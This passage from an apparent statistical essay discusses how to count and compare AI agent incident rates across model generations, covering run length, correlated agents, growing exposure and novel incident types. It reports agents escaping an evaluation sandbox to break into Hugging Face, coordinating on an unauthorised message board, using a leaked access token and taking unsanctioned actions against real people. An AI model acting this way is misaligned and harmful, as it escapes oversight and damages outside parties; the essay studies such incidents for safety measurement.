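A run can go wrong at an attempt only if it reaches that attempt, so finishing and stopping safely both protect against later incidents. Throughout the table, e is 0.2% and the chance of stopping safely is also 0.2% per attempt. The chance of finishing is 1.6% per attempt on a solvable task and zero on an impossible one.

| Attempts allowed | Incident if the task is solvable | Incident if it is impossible |
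|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 49% |

An analyst who compared an old model limited to 10 attempts with a new one allowed 1,000 would find that the new model's incident rate was five to 25 times as high, even though the two models were equally likely to cause an incident on any given attempt.

Run length could also explain part of the difference between Sol and Astra. If every attempt had the same risk and no run ended early, Astra would have needed 5.3 times as many attempts per run to get from 6.3% to 29.2%. This calculation doesn't show that length caused the difference, but it is a reason to publish the number of attempts alongside the rate. Similarly, AISI has found that agents appear more capable when evaluators let them use more computing power.

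Bouke's model needs data that hardly anyone publishes. None of the 102 evaluations reported everything required, and 79 didn't separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. The review also has limitations: it has a single author, and two readers of the 22 incident reports agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task had been possible. Those classifications affect the number of incidents attributed to impossible tasks, but not the formula.

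### One incident or 700?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

Suppose the relevant exposure is 10 million agent-hours. Counting the intrusion once gives 0.1 incidents per million hours, with an interval of 0.0025 to 0.56. Counting each agent gives 70 per million, with an interval of 65 to 75. Counting each agent repeats the mistake of counting Fukushima as three accidents, and makes the interval much too narrow relative to the estimate. OpenAI's explanation of the incident includes impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents, so whatever led one agent to join probably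 influenced many others.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much evidence such a group provides. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' outcomes, N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents are worth about ten.

Dependence also makes it hard to predict whether a group will cause any incidents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping, and the chances are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one escapes. If either all of them escape or none do, the chance is 0.1%. Agents could also teach each other how to escape, which would raise each agent's chance. Bouke therefore treats independence as something to establish before relying on it.

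Analysts also have to decide how to count smaller incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. A single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) led with the 19 actions. The rate is 8% if an analyst counts the runs with unsanctioned actions, and 16 per 100 runs if she counts the actions. She could also count everything as one incident, since AISI thinks unclear instructions about internet use may have contributed to all the actions.

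Even models from different companies weren't independent in that evaluation. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Similarly, three of Bouke's 22 incidents involved models from Google, Anthropic and Meta in evaluations by the same outside firm, Irregular. If the same fault in the test environment caused all three, counting by cause would give one incident instead of the three counted by developer.

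The number of agents involved is still worth recording, because 700 agents can do more damage than one. An analyst can treat it as the size of the incident and estimate it separately from the frequency. If developers run agents in ever larger groups, each incident may involve more agents even while incidents become less frequent, and a count of incidents alone would miss that trend.

### Exposure can outgrow improvement

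As with the delivery vans, a falling rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the rate is multiplied by 0.54 each generation and exposure triples, the expected number of incidents is multiplied by 0.54 × 3, or about 1.6. In the invented record, generation 4 would have 0.94 incidents per million hours, or 2.8 over 3 million hours, compared with a fitted 1.7 for generation 3. The expected number would fall only if exposure grew by less than a factor of 1.84 per generation.

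The rate of frontier AI incidents may already have fallen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report from insurers and AI researchers, combines several public sources into an index of frontier AI incidents and another of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

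Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The incident index uses public databases, so under-reporting affects it. The usage index is hard to interpret because it draws on message counts, business spending and tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If a newer model uses ten times as many tokens on the same task, incidents per token fall by 90% with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues also suggest that users have learned where AI works reliably, which reduces risk, but that reduction doesn't come from the models.

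According to the same report, the worst losses are growing. Its examples range from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If the average loss per incident doubled while incidents rose fourfold, total losses would rise eightfold, despite the 80% fall in the rate. Pooling incident counts across generations can't show the growth in loss per incident, because every incident counts as one regardless of how much harm it caused.

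### New kinds of incident

The most serious objection to pooling is that old records can only include incidents that old models were capable of causing. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had run for 10 million hours without breaking into a well-defended network. By the rule of three, the upper limit would be 0.3 such incidents per million hours. But if Sol was incapable of breaking in, those hours contained no opportunity for an incident. The relevant exposure is then zero, and Sol's hours should get a discount weight of zero when predicting how often Astra will cause this type of incident.

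The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the invented agent's 23 incidents included five kinds that occurred only once, the estimate would be 5/23, or about 22%. The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same process as the others, so the estimate is probably too low for a much more capable generation.

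AISI calls information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing a model, and its Astra simulations tested for behaviour that had already occurred in real incidents. But it says that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident in a similar way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* explains how one of its honeypot tests, which tempt a model to break a rule, relates to the incident and to the model's training. Training matters because a model trained on similar cases might pass the test and still fail in a different setting. The card cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Documents like these use an old incident as a test case, so nobody has to decide how many hours of the old model's operation should count towards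 the new one.

Trout and colleagues agree that past losses, which insurers normally use to set prices, won't be enough on their own for AI agents. They note that the length of task an agent can complete is doubling about every four months, so a model based on past losses will always lag behind. They propose adding technical tests of each customer's current system and using the scores as a partial substitute for loss data.

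They also see an advantage in how quickly AI systems change. They estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars, 45 for aircraft and 50 for nuclear plants. A lesson from one AI incident can therefore reach the next generation within a year. Their best precedent is anaesthesia, where insurers and doctors pooled malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the programme is widely credited with much of the decline.

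The reply is convincing for faults that recur. Instructions that fail to set limits on internet use, for example, can cause trouble with any model, and developers can fix them after a single incident. The reply is less convincing for estimating rates, because with a short cycle the system changes before anyone has collected much data. The Australian incident took 98 days to become public, about two fifths of an eight-month cycle. Anaesthetists, by contrast, had decades to learn from their claims while their patients' bodies stayed much the same.
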